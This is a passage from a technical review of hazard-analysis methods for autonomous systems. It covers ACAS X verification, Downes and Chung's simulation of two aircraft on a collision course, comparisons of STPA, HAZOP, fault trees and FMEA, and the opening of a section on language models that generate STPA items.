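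In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without intervention, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed each other. ACAS X instructs the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb, so that aircraft levels off and the other descends to within 67 feet of its height just as they pass. The developers traced the error mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would pass each other, and began to improve that part of the system.

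In another case, a "do not climb" advisory leads to a near collision if the pilot climbs harder during the three seconds before reacting. In the other two cases that Jeannin and colleagues describe, ACAS X gives no advice when it should. One intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and descending from 1,000 feet above, and the other is about seven seconds from horizontal conflict. All three cases assume that the pilot does something unhelpful before the next advisory takes effect, which is a possible but pessimistic assumption.

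Many of the counterexamples were also false alarms, because the first model required each advisory to stay safe indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. They gave the developers test cases based on these counterexamples.

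The proof covers the safety condition, not ACAS X itself. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because they did not check the interpolated values between its points. They also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The ACAS X team had independently found one unsafe "do not climb" advisory through simulation, so simulation can also find such errors, but it cannot show that a whole region is safe.

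Jeannin and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier study of ACAS X that used probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely various unwanted events were. That study used much the same simplified model of motion as the designers did. Analysts would have to repeat it for each new table, whereas they can reuse the safety conditions from Jeannin and colleagues' work.

Researchers have since reused the ACAS X models and their safe regions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated an encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible manoeuvres. They identified conditions under which the equipped aircraft can always escape, provided the intruder's manoeuvres stay within limits that the equipped aircraft can overcome. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential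 Dynamic Logic* (2024) used the original safe regions to check neural networks that give collision-avoidance advice. The check was exhaustive for intruders in level flight. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) used one of the ACAS X models as a test case for carrying a safety proof over to a rewritten model.

Adoption of ACAS X has been slower. According to an undated FAA presentation, the technical standard for ACAS X took effect in February 2020, but nobody had yet applied for certification under it. The European Union (2025) now lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes meet its requirement to carry a collision avoidance system with ACAS Xa, the version for such aircraft, instead of the older system. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

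### Modelling hazards and mitigations together

The ACAS X proof deals with one hazard, but a robot on a street faces several at once, and escaping one can lead to another. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) proposes a model that contains both the hazards and the actions that reduce them. It is built on a *process model*, which describes what the robot and its surroundings can do. Each *risk factor* divides the states of the process model into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. An event that leads into the risky states is an *endangerment*, and one that leads out of them is a *mitigation*.

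The delivery robot could have one risk factor for traffic and another for pedestrians. Stopping in the far lane for a pedestrian is then a mitigation for the pedestrian factor and an endangerment for the traffic factor, so the conflict is visible in the model.

Two factors with three regions each have nine combinations, and ten factors have 59,049. Gleirscher therefore adds constraints between factors, which remove many combinations. For example, a constraint can state that one risk arises only if another is already present. The aim is to build the model into the robot, so that it can recognise a risky state and choose a mitigation while operating. The framework is mainly qualitative, so it could represent the conflict in the lane, but engineers would need estimates of likelihood and severity to decide between stopping and driving on.

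Gleirscher's model leaves some states unlabelled, which is realistic because few teams can classify every state. Gleirscher prefers to treat these states as permitted until analysis shows them to be dangerous, since the opposite rule could prevent a robot from doing anything. This is reasonable in a fenced factory, where engineers know most of what can happen, but on a public road it allows the robot to enter situations that nobody has considered.

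### Situations missing from the model

*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) explains why some environments cannot be listed in full. An environment model contains actions that the machine controls and others that it does not. If the model is finite, an algorithm can find every plan that reaches the goal and avoids bad states whatever the environment does. A thermostat's surroundings are simple enough for engineers to write a complete controller in advance. Vehicles and people come and go unpredictably around a driverless car, and traffic rules are hard to formalise. Environment models are generally infinite, and engineers cannot generate an explicit controller that covers every case when the model is infinite or very complex.

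Sifakis notes that a machine can instead search a limited distance ahead from its current state, which may be enough for simple goals such as avoiding a harmful state. The delivery robot could search five seconds ahead before leaving the kerb. It would still need a model of what can happen in that time, because a search that includes only cars already in view would miss one that turns in from a side street.

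More computing power helps with state explosion, but it does not add what the model leaves out, such as a side street. Dobi and colleagues observe that engineering models often describe what a system should do rather than everything it can do. In their truck study, their industrial partner supplied the lists of hazards and driving situations, and the situations included a car wash and parking on a slope. A program could combine the listed hazards and situations with component faults, but it could not generate new situations.

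A shared model can make this worse. If safety analysts start from the designers' model, their analysis agrees with the design but also leaves out whatever the model leaves out. Jeannin and colleagues kept their model independent of the one that produced the ACAS X table, so an error in the designers' assumptions would not automatically reappear in the check. A second model takes more work, and someone has to keep it up to date with the design. For the delivery robot, a reasonable compromise would be to share the description of the robot but have people outside the design team describe the street.

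## A combined model of two aircraft on a collision course

Clive Downes of the defence company BAE Systems and Paul Chung, a computer scientist at Loughborough University, doubted that any single kind of model would find every important hazard. Between 2010 and 2013 they combined several kinds and tried them on one situation, an unmanned aircraft on a collision course with another aircraft.

An unmanned aircraft that shares airspace with others needs a "sense and avoid" function to do the work of a pilot looking out of the window. It detects traffic and advises when and which way to turn. Downes and Chung wanted to find the hazards that wrong or late advice creates. *Hazards in advising autonomy* (Downes, Chung and Morris, 2010) began the project. Their early work included a model of the aircraft certification process, which they used to decide what a new kind of hazard analysis should contribute.

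Downes and Chung set out the hypothesis in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, a 2011 workshop paper with the same main title. They argued that accidents in complex systems come from deviations and from unforeseen interactions that violate safety constraints, so "a narrowly focused technique is unlikely to identify all the major problems". They predicted that HAZOP and STAMP together would assess such events best, and that one overarching model could unify the two. They also expected gaps to remain until the model included phases of flight and probabilities. To test these predictions, they proposed comparing the unified method with a conventional functional hazard assessment of the same example.

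### Scoring six pairs of methods

They chose HAZOP and STAMP through a scoring exercise. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, a conference paper from later in 2011, Downes and Chung considered four methods: HAZOP, STAMP, FMEA (with fault trees) and functional failure analysis, which examines the ways a function can go wrong. They listed 16 features that a hazard analysis might cover and gave each pair of methods nine, three, one or no points for each feature.

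| Pair | Points | Deduction | Net score | Features covered, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP and STAMP | 64 | 18 | 46 | 14 |
| STAMP and FMEA | 58 | 30 | 28 | 12 |
| HAZOP and FMEA | 55 | 27 | 28 | 11 |
| STAMP and functional failure analysis | 52 | 36 | 16 | 10 |
| HAZOP and functional failure analysis | 52 | 36 | 16 | 10 |
| FMEA and functional failure analysis | 48 | 48 | 0 | 8 |

For each feature a pair lacks, it loses the highest mark that any pair earned for that feature. HAZOP and STAMP lose nine points for not covering phases of flight and nine for not covering failure rates, the two gaps identified in the hypothesis. The pair with a net score of zero makes up most of a conventional functional hazard assessment. Downes and Chung therefore argue that HAZOP and STAMP would complement the conventional methods, though they admit to making this case "somewhat subjectively".

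The ranking does not depend much on the number of points per feature, because counting the features covered gives almost the same order. But it depends heavily on which features are on the list. Four features each give the combination of HAZOP and STAMP nine points and the conventional pair none: deviations, experts' knowledge, violated safety constraints and complex dynamics. Without those four, the conventional pair would come first with 36 points and HAZOP with STAMP last with 10. HAZOP is by definition a search for deviations and STAMP is about safety constraints, so some of their points follow from their definitions. Deviations and dynamics probably matter for an autonomous aircraft, but the scoring assumes this and is not evidence for it.

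### Turning the rules of the air into numbers

In the scenario, the unmanned aircraft is flying in poor visibility towards a landmark that pilots use for navigation. A light aircraft is heading for the same landmark at the same height, and its pilot is unaware of the danger. The unmanned aircraft must stay at least 500 feet horizontally from the light aircraft.

Downes and Chung describe the other aircraft as "non-cooperative" traffic. In aviation this usually means that an aircraft does not broadcast its position. Here the aircraft still follows the UK's Rules of the Air, and its only other goal is to keep its heading. Under these rules, an aircraft gives way to another on its right. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. An aircraft being overtaken has right of way, and an aircraft with right of way holds its course.

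A simulation needs a turn rate at every moment, so Downes and Chung converted the rules into a table. The rate, in degrees per second, depends on where the other aircraft and the aircraft's own destination are. Positive numbers are turns to the right.

| Other aircraft | Destination to the left | Ahead | To the right | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left (hold course) | 0 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
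| Head-on (give way) | +24 | +6 | +12 | +24 |
| On the right (give way) | +24 | +24 | +6 | +12 |
| Overtaking (hold course) | −3 | 0 | −12 | −6 |

They put the table into a *fuzzy controller*, in which a situation can belong partly to one row and partly to another. Suppose the destination is ahead and the other aircraft counts as 70% head-on and 30% on the right. A common way of blending the two rows gives a turn rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 24 = 11.4 degrees per second.

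### Three behaviours and two errors

Downes and Chung arranged the unmanned aircraft's three behaviours in a subsumption architecture. The lowest layer returns the aircraft to its original heading, the middle layer applies the table, and the top layer makes an emergency turn away from traffic that has come too close. They use the diagram to state what the aircraft should do, and accept that the real software might look quite different.

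They represented errors without modelling the faulty software. To find out what happens when an aircraft misjudges its distance from traffic, an engineer could build the tracking algorithm and look for its mistakes. Downes and Chung instead worked out from the geometry how large an error could be before the aircraft failed to recognise the conflict. If *e* is an estimate with plausible limits *e*low and *e*high, the aircraft behaves as intended only if

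*e*low < *e* < *e*high

for every such estimate. Otherwise the model treats the threat as undetected, and the aircraft probably carries on as before. The modeller can push the error as far as an absurd value, such as a negative distance that puts the traffic on the wrong side of the encounter.

A sharp limit of this kind makes the model simple enough to explore, but in reality the probability of detection falls gradually. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra of Delft University of Technology treated position and velocity errors in drones as random noise and calculated the probability of detecting a conflict. This probability depended on the geometry of the encounter as well as the size of the errors, and it fell below 50% when the time until the predicted conflict equalled the system's look-ahead time.

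The other error is a delay between perceiving a threat and responding to it. At 94.25 knots, the speed Downes and Chung used for their main results, two aircraft flying straight at each other close at about 318 feet per second. One second of delay therefore brings them closer by more than half the 500-foot minimum. In a head-on encounter, overestimating the distance by 318 feet can have the same effect as reacting a second late, so an analyst who sees only a late turn cannot tell which error caused it.

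### One loop for each aircraft

All of this runs as a system dynamics simulation. Each aircraft's position and heading are stocks. If *ψ* is the heading, measured clockwise from north, *r* the turn rate and *v* the speed, each small time step Δ*t* adds

- *r* Δ*t* to the heading
- *v* sin *ψ* Δ*t* to the distance east
- *v* cos *ψ* Δ*t* to the distance north.

The new positions change the bearing of each aircraft from the other. The bearing selects a row of the table, which gives the next turn rate. Each aircraft is therefore in a feedback loop, and the loops are linked because every turn by one aircraft changes what the other responds to. Downes and Chung model the true positions separately from the positions the unmanned aircraft perceives, and apply the two errors to the perceived positions.

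They built the model from the bottom up, starting with the physics, although safety assessments usually work down from functions to parts. They hoped that pieces built this way would be easier to reuse, and planned to add operators and managers later.

### Half a nautical mile apart

The published results start with the aircraft half a nautical mile (3,038 feet) apart. Their speed is 94.25 knots, probably because a turn of 3 degrees per second at that speed has a radius of half a nautical mile. The encounter begins very late, since two aircraft flying straight at each other at that speed would collide in less than ten seconds.

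Downes and Chung varied the angle between the aircraft. At 234°, both follow the rules and pass within 449.32 feet of each other, about 10% less than the minimum. At 243°, the emergency behaviour takes over and they come no closer than 1,787.84 feet. The difference is large, though the hundredths of a foot come from the computer's arithmetic and don't indicate how accurately the model would predict a real encounter.

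The unsafe case at 234° is more instructive because both aircraft manoeuvre legally. An analyst who checked each aircraft against the Rules of the Air would find nothing wrong, since the rules state who gives way but do not guarantee any particular distance. The emergency turn at 243° gave four times the separation, so part of the problem is the condition for switching between layers. At 234° the unmanned aircraft kept following the rules even though this brought the two aircraft too close together. A designer could make the emergency layer switch on sooner, but the unmanned aircraft would then override the rules more often, and other pilots rely on those rules to predict what it will do.

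Near 238.5°, the unmanned aircraft begins to turn left to pass behind traffic coming from its right. Downes and Chung had expected a change of this kind, but in their table an aircraft turns left only if another is overtaking it. The left turn therefore probably comes from the emergency layer, which turns the aircraft away from the traffic.

Across all angles, they found five distinct behaviours:

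| Behaviour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Entrainment | The aircraft settle on parallel tracks at nearly the same speed |
| Direct avoidance | The unmanned aircraft follows the rules and avoids the traffic |
| Avoidance with reduced separation | It follows the rules but passes closer |
| Loss of safe separation | It has too little room to complete its right turn |
| Suppressed rules | The emergency layer overrides the Rules of the Air |

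To pass behind traffic from the right, an aircraft has to turn towards the side the traffic is coming from. At half a nautical mile and certain angles, there is not enough space for this turn, which causes the loss of separation.

Entrainment, in which the two aircraft keep flying side by side, was the least expected behaviour. It probably occurs because two aircraft side by side at the same speed keep the same bearing from each other, so the inputs to the table stop changing and nothing in the rules separates them again. The specification contains no instruction to fly in formation, and neither aircraft could do it alone, so entrainment is a clear case of emergent behaviour. It also affects safety, because an aircraft that cannot get past its neighbour cannot return to its route.

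Varying one quantity in this way would also help with the delivery robot. Suppose the robot sets off in a five-second gap in traffic while a pedestrian is standing at the far kerb. If the pedestrian leaves within three seconds, the robot clears the road after four seconds without stopping. If the pedestrian leaves after three and a half seconds, the robot stops briefly and still clears the road half a second before the car arrives. If the pedestrian stays longer than four seconds, the robot is in the lane when the car comes. A designer who tried only a two-second wait would not discover this problem.

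### Limits of the encounter

Downes and Chung call the scenario a "toy-problem". It is two-dimensional, so it leaves out climbing and descending, the manoeuvres that ACAS X and its predecessor tell pilots to use to resolve conflicts. It also has only one intruder, so the results don't cover cases where avoiding one aircraft leads to a conflict with a third.

A flat model also makes the sharpest turns in the table look easier than they are. To turn at 24 degrees per second at 94.25 knots while staying level, an aircraft has to bank at about 64 degrees, and its wings have to support 2.3 times its weight. It also needs time to roll into the turn, which matters in an encounter that lasts ten seconds. A modeller could include that time in the response delay.

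Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reports that others validate collision avoidance systems using fast simulations of large sets of encounters, and have given only limited attention to sensor errors and differences in how pilots perform. By contrast, Downes and Chung model one type of encounter but include misjudgement and delay from the start. Their results are good evidence that lawful behaviour can produce an unsafe pass, but do not indicate how often this would happen, because the angles and distances were not chosen to match real traffic.

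Downes and Chung measured separation instead of estimating how often aircraft would collide because they expected people to judge such a system as much by whether it could cause near misses as by speculative collision rates. They suggested linking the simulated hazards to the categories that the UK Airprox Board uses for reported near misses. Seven of the 11 categories they list are for causes attributed to a pilot, such as "late sighting of conflicting traffic". For an aircraft without a pilot, the equivalent of a late sighting is a delay in the sensing system, which their model already includes.

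### Working back from the effect to the cause

In a simulation, the modeller sets an error and sees how close the aircraft come. A designer who sees a dangerous pass needs to work backwards to find which flaw most likely caused it. To support this reasoning, Downes and Chung combined an adapted form of STPA with a Bayesian network.

They started with STPA's basic control loop and placed the layered behaviours and the aircraft's picture of its surroundings inside the controller. They also connected the loop to the other aircraft's loop, because separation depends on both aircraft and neither controls it alone. The analysis then has five steps:

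1. Apply a guideword such as LATE to the command to manoeuvre. The result is an *inadequate control action*, an older name for an unsafe control action.
2. Go round the loop and ask what flaw in each part could cause it.
3. For each flaw, add a safety constraint that would counter it.
4. Choose a design decision that enforces the constraint.
5. Repeat until the analysts are satisfied that the system is safe.

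They used seven guidewords: NO, WRONG, EARLY, LATE, LESS, MORE and CONFLICTING. CONFLICTING has no direct counterpart among STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and it suits a machine whose layers can command different turns. They recorded the results in an extended HAZOP table with columns for the phase of flight and the class of airspace. The table also separates what the aircraft must do from what its designers must decide.

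The network has 15 possible control flaws and seven inadequate control actions. Earlier researchers had built a similar network for ship navigation entirely from accident data, but a new unmanned aircraft has no accident record. Downes and Chung therefore took at least part of the network's structure from the HAZOP table. If the table lists a flaw as a cause of a deviation, the network links the two. This also keeps the network manageable, because a deviation with four possible flaws needs probabilities for 2⁴ = 16 combinations, while one linked to all 15 would need 32,768.

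To see how the inference works, suppose a simulated delivery robot ends up in the lane with too little time to clear it. The analyst considers two flaws, an outdated measurement of the gap and a misjudged distance to the car, and assumes for simplicity that at most one is present.

| Cause | Probability before the run | Probability that it leads to this hazard | Product | Probability after the run |
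|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated measurement | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 63% |
| Misjudged distance | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 24% |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 13% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.127. The outcome alone does not distinguish an outdated measurement from a misjudged distance, but the record of the run can help. Suppose it shows that the robot's estimate of the car's distance was correct at the time. If that happens 90% of the time without a distance flaw but only 10% of the time with one, an outdated measurement becomes 80% likely and a misjudged distance only 3%.

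Downes and Chung apply this kind of reasoning to a whole encounter. As the simulation runs, they feed the network the perceived bearing of the traffic, separation, turn rate and similar quantities, each sorted into a few broad ranges. The network returns a changing degree of belief in each inadequate control action, so an analyst can see when a manoeuvre began to look late or conflicting.

Because the modeller knows which error is present in a simulation, the network can be tested by inserting a flaw, hiding it from the network and checking whether the network identifies it. The two papers of 2011 do not report how often it would do so. In *Hazards in advising autonomy*, Downes and Chung (2012) describe the inference as a way to diagnose design faults from the concept stage onwards. They present a method of measuring the validity of their results, with an example, but had not yet processed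 the measurements.

### A place in aircraft certification

Downes and Chung wanted engineers to use the method within the existing safety process. ARP 4754A, published in 2010, is the SAE guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems, and its companion ARP 4761 describes methods for assessing their safety. According to Downes and Chung, neither mentions HAZOP, although air traffic services already use it. Using different methods in the two fields made sense while aircraft equipment and human operations were separate subjects. They are harder to separate in an unmanned aircraft, whose control is spread over onboard software, radio links, a ground station and an operator.

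They also criticise the methods that ARP 4761 recommends. Following Leveson, they argue that fault trees describe chains of events and miss indirect relationships. They reject *Markov analysis*, which calculates how a system moves between states, because they think it assumes the system has settled into a steady condition. This objection is overstated, since engineers can use a Markov model to calculate how probabilities change during a flight. Their stronger objection is that these methods need a probability for each failure or change of state, and nobody has those probabilities for two aircraft drifting onto parallel tracks.

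Chung had helped to develop some of the existing computer support for HAZOP. HAZID, a program for chemical plants, uses a library of components to trace deviations through a plant. This works well for a plant running at fixed settings, but a mobile machine keeps adjusting to its surroundings, so Downes and Chung added a dynamic simulation.

The proposal extends the preliminary safety assessment of a whole aircraft. Engineers begin with the aircraft's goals, its intended use and plausible misuse. They fill in the extended HAZOP table, simulate the encounters identified in it and run the results through the network. If the inferred causes do not match the table, they revise the table or the network and repeat the simulation. The resulting failure conditions, with their severity and rough likelihood, then go into the conventional functional hazard assessment.

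The combined model identifies hazards that the conventional process would probably have missed, but someone has to maintain a HAZOP table, a control loop, a simulation and a network that all describe the same aircraft. Downes and Chung planned to connect the models in SysML, with labels that link each flaw to its safety constraints and design decisions. Engineers would still have to check every model after a design change, and the papers give no estimate of the work involved.

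### Asking experts and rolling dice

Downes (2013) turned the project into a doctoral thesis, *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*. Its hypothesis is that dynamic simulation can improve a conventional HAZOP, which is narrower than the earlier question of which pair of methods is best. Downes calls the result an *enhanced HAZOP*.

In one test, Downes showed people with relevant expertise the behaviour that the model had produced and gave them a questionnaire. Downes and Chung had explained in 2011 that the purpose was to learn whether experts could have worked out the same outcomes and causes unaided. Downes concluded that the quality of the analysis depends on the participants' experience and expertise, and that probabilities from a simulation might make up for some of what they lack.

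The conclusion is believable, and it matches the experience of people who have seen a HAZOP's results depend on who took part. But the questionnaire compares experts with a model, and either could be wrong. If experts fail to foresee entrainment, this is good evidence that the modelled rules have consequences that are hard to guess. Whether real aircraft would do the same depends on the turn rates, the delays and the missing third dimension.

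Downes then ran an improved model of the encounter many times with randomly chosen inputs, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Downes used the results to update the Bayesian network, so that its probabilities reflected both a HAZOP team's beliefs and the model's behaviour. Downes defends using probability as a degree of belief because many of the situations are unique or hypothetical, so nobody could repeat them to count how often each outcome occurs.

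A small example shows how such a combination can work, and where it needs care. Suppose experts think that a certain flaw makes a manoeuvre late 20% of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten observations, two of them late. In 40 simulated runs with the flaw, the manoeuvre is late 24 times. The combined estimate is

(2 + 24) / (10 + 40) = 0.52.

With 1,000 runs and 600 late manoeuvres, the estimate would be 602/1,010, or about 0.60, and the experts' opinion would barely affect it. Extra runs take almost no effort, but they only describe the model's behaviour more precisely and add no new information about real aircraft. An analyst therefore has to limit the simulation's weight according to how far the model can be trusted, which more runs cannot establish.

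Downes also wanted a number that would flag possible emergent behaviour, and chose the *Lyapunov exponent*. It measures how quickly two almost identical runs of a system grow apart. If they differ by *d*₀ at the start and by *d*(*t*) after *t* seconds, the exponent is roughly

*λ* = (1/*t*) ln(*d*(*t*)/*d*₀).

If runs that start one foot apart are 20 feet apart after ten seconds, *λ* is ln(20)/10, or about 0.3 per second, and the difference doubles every 2.3 seconds. Small differences grow when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative. Downes associated the measure with the deviation under study to help identify deviations whose effects deserve a closer look.

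This should work well near a boundary between behaviours. Two nearly identical encounters end very differently if one is just below the angle at which the emergency layer takes over and the other is just above it, and a large exponent would draw an analyst's attention there. But a large exponent does not prove that anything unexpected is happening, since a switch that designers put in deliberately also produces one.

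The exponent could also miss emergent behaviour that makes runs converge. In entrainment, aircraft that start at slightly different angles end up on parallel tracks, so the differences in their headings probably shrink or stay the same. The exponent would then be negative or close to zero, even though entrainment was the least expected behaviour in the original study. An analyst would need another measure to detect it, such as how long the bearing between the aircraft stays constant.

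Other researchers have since used STPA with Bayesian networks to estimate risk while a machine is operating. In 2011, Downes and Chung proposed comparing the full method with a conventional functional hazard assessment, but Downes's summary of the thesis reports the questionnaire, the simulations and the exponent, and no such trial. A trial would need separate teams to analyse the same aircraft with each method, and a list of hazards that neither team had seen. Without one, the case for combining the models rests on a single encounter in which the simulation revealed an unsafe but lawful pass.

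## Which method finds more hazards

Downes and Chung rated STPA and HAZOP as complementary. Leveson had argued years earlier that HAZOP's results are a subset of STPA's, because a limit on a dangerous deviation is only one type of safety constraint. Downes's questionnaire suggested instead that the results depend heavily on who takes part.

If Leveson is right, a team using HAZOP or a fault tree should find no hazards that a competent STPA team misses. If the methods are complementary, each team should find hazards that the other misses. If the analysts matter most, two teams using the same method should differ in what they find about as much as two teams using different methods.

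### A fault tree for mid-air collisions

Leveson tested STPA on TCAS II, the collision-warning system that ACAS X is meant to replace, and compared the results with an existing fault tree. Engineers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had built the tree for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air. It has nearly 300 boxes covering the equipment, the pilot and the ground controller. Leveson considered it the best fault tree yet made for a complex system that relies on software.

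According to Leveson, the STPA analysis listed more unsafe commands than MITRE's and explained more fully why each might occur. MITRE's engineers ended some branches at a human error, such as the pilot doing the wrong thing because of information on the traffic display. An STPA analyst would go on to ask what information was missing or misleading, and why.

The tree also left out the main factors in the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, the worst accident involving TCAS. One pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the ground controller, and followed the controller. STPA analysts routinely look for this kind of conflict between two controllers.

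Leveson knew about the collision when making the comparison and admits that hindsight may have influenced it. The paper also gives no count of STPA's results to compare with the 300 boxes and doesn't match the two analyses item by item, so it doesn't establish that STPA covers everything in the tree.

MITRE's engineers had started much as STPA analysts do, by listing the wrong control actions of each component. Part of the difference may therefore come from how long each team kept asking "why?", and a fault tree team could also keep asking. Leveson says that much of the STPA analysis could be drawn as a fault tree. On this account, the advantage of STPA is a procedure for working out what to ask next, where fault tree analysts have to rely on their imagination.

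### Twenty-one students and three methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, so a strong group would help all three methods equally. The groups analysed a different system each time, from a set of a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The students did not know the hypotheses.

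| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups found the most hazards but took the longest. Extra time does not explain their whole lead, because they wrote down roughly 10% more hazards per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault tree groups. They also used almost all of their two hours, so they might have found more hazards with more time.

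Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of true items that someone finds. Here it means the share of everything the students reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which is possible only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if duplicates counted separately. For example, if two groups each report ten requirements and have five in common, there are 15 different requirements. Each group has found 67% of them, and the two shares add up to 133%. It is hard to believe that the methods never overlapped on something as simple as a train door, so the row probably measures how much each group wrote. It cannot show whether STPA users found requirements that the others missed.

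The second row has a different weakness, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their list of requirement types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which suits STPA. Even so, STPA led FMEA by only seven percentage points.

The experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each method, from students with little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner accept that professionals might perform differently. They also had an interest in the outcome, because the doctoral project behind this work was developing a method and a software tool based on STPA, as Abdulkhaleq describes in *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*. The project led to a joint paper with Leveson in the same year.

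A 2014 case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite, has the same difficulty. Leveson and colleagues reported in that study that STPA revealed hazards that the standard civil aviation process had omitted, especially those involving software and people.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA. It did not include HAZOP, so it provides no evidence about whether STPA would make a HAZOP unnecessary.

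### 113 malfunctions and five hazards

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied both HAZOP and STPA to one generic system that steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. Their study, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, was done for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. For the HAZOP, they listed 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane markings, and applied seven guidewords to each. The guidewords cover a function stopping, doing too much, doing too little, cutting in and out, acting in the wrong direction, starting without a request and getting stuck.

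Applying seven guidewords to 24 functions gives 168 combinations. Some guidewords do not suit some functions, while others can have more than one meaning. The team identified 153 malfunctions and judged that 113 could lead to a hazard.

Hawkins uses this HAZOP as a detailed example in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide from the University of York, but notes that the HAZOP focuses more on malfunctioning components than on the behaviour of the car. The 113 malfunctions lead to only five hazards at the level of the car, such as leaving the lane because the system steers too little.

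The total of 113 is a poor measure of coverage because it depends on how the team divided up the functions. The team treated detecting the left and right markings as separate functions, each with seven hazardous malfunctions. Combining them would have reduced the total to 106 without leaving out any danger. Another six malfunctions belong to a function for alerting the driver, which the team included for completeness but considered outside the scope of the hazard analysis. Becker and colleagues warn that their list is not exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement.

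A table with every cell filled in can still omit hazards. For example, the seven guidewords don't include LATE, so a team using them on the delivery robot would have to think of the two-second delay before "go" under some other heading.

The team also judged similar malfunctions differently. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) classes a system that "does not deactivate" as hazardous, but not one "stuck in activated mode". It also classes a system that does not activate as harmless, but one stuck in deactivated mode as hazardous. For the latter, it lists the hazard as leaving the lane while lane centring is engaged, which is hard to reconcile with a system that cannot be switched on.

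The STPA covered six control actions and, according to Hawkins, identified more than 1,000 causes of unsafe control actions. Spending five minutes reviewing each of these causes and each hazardous malfunction would take more than two weeks.

STPA initially produced six hazards and HAZOP five. The sixth was that neither the driver nor the car is steering. After discussing it, the analysts decided that it belonged under poorly coordinated handovers between driver and car, which was already on the HAZOP list. The initial difference was therefore one of wording, and both methods ended with the same five hazards.

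This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The same project team produced both lists, so ideas from one analysis could have influenced the other. The study also aimed mainly to find hazards caused by electrical and electronic failures, whereas supporters of STPA claim its greatest advantage is in finding hazards that arise when nothing has failed.

Wording affects the count for the delivery robot too. The HAZOP worksheet has one row for a late "go". The STPA table has one row for giving "go" when the next car is less than four seconds away, and another for giving it more than one second after a car comes within five seconds. If the car keeps a steady speed, both STPA rows describe the same danger, but counting rows would give STPA two findings and HAZOP one.

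### Recent comparisons

Researchers still combine the two methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that the researchers are developing to hold patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for commands that become unsafe because of what the user does.

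They found that many hazards arose without a broken part, because an action was mistimed or people misunderstood what the robot was doing. But they applied each method to a different part of the problem, so we can't tell from the study which would have found more hazards. SHARD weakens one of Leveson's arguments, that every attempt to extend HAZOP to software had turned into an FMEA of the software. Its guidewords include EARLY and LATE, and analysts apply them to the information that passes between parts of a system.

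Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, compared methods that engineers might build into a shared design model, including FMEA, functional hazard assessment and a newer method, functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP). In FFIP, engineers give each component normal and failed states, then simulate faults to see which functions get worse or stop. This can reveal that when one electrical substation shuts down, its load moves to its neighbours and overloads them.

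Shefa and Topcu judged the three methods on eight criteria, using the existing literature. They credited FFIP with handling combined failures and the spread of faults, and the two older methods with rating severity and likelihood. They concluded that FFIP suits modern interconnected systems better, although FMEA is the method engineers have mostly connected to their design models so far.

Like Downes and Chung, who scored pairs of methods, Shefa and Topcu compared descriptions of methods rather than their results on the same system. Their comparison did not include STPA. They list dependence on subjective judgement only for the two older methods, but FFIP's users also have to choose the failed states and decide when a function counts as degraded. FFIP simulations start from a fault, so an engineer using FFIP on the A320 might never have simulated the Warsaw landing, in which the braking devices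 worked as specified.

### What language models add

Language models are attractive for STPA because they can quickly produce the long lists it requires. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old, to write 50 of each for an aircraft braking system in the STPA handbook. The model received a diagram of the control structure, lists of losses and hazards, and some examples. People familiar with STPA then rated the results.

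| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
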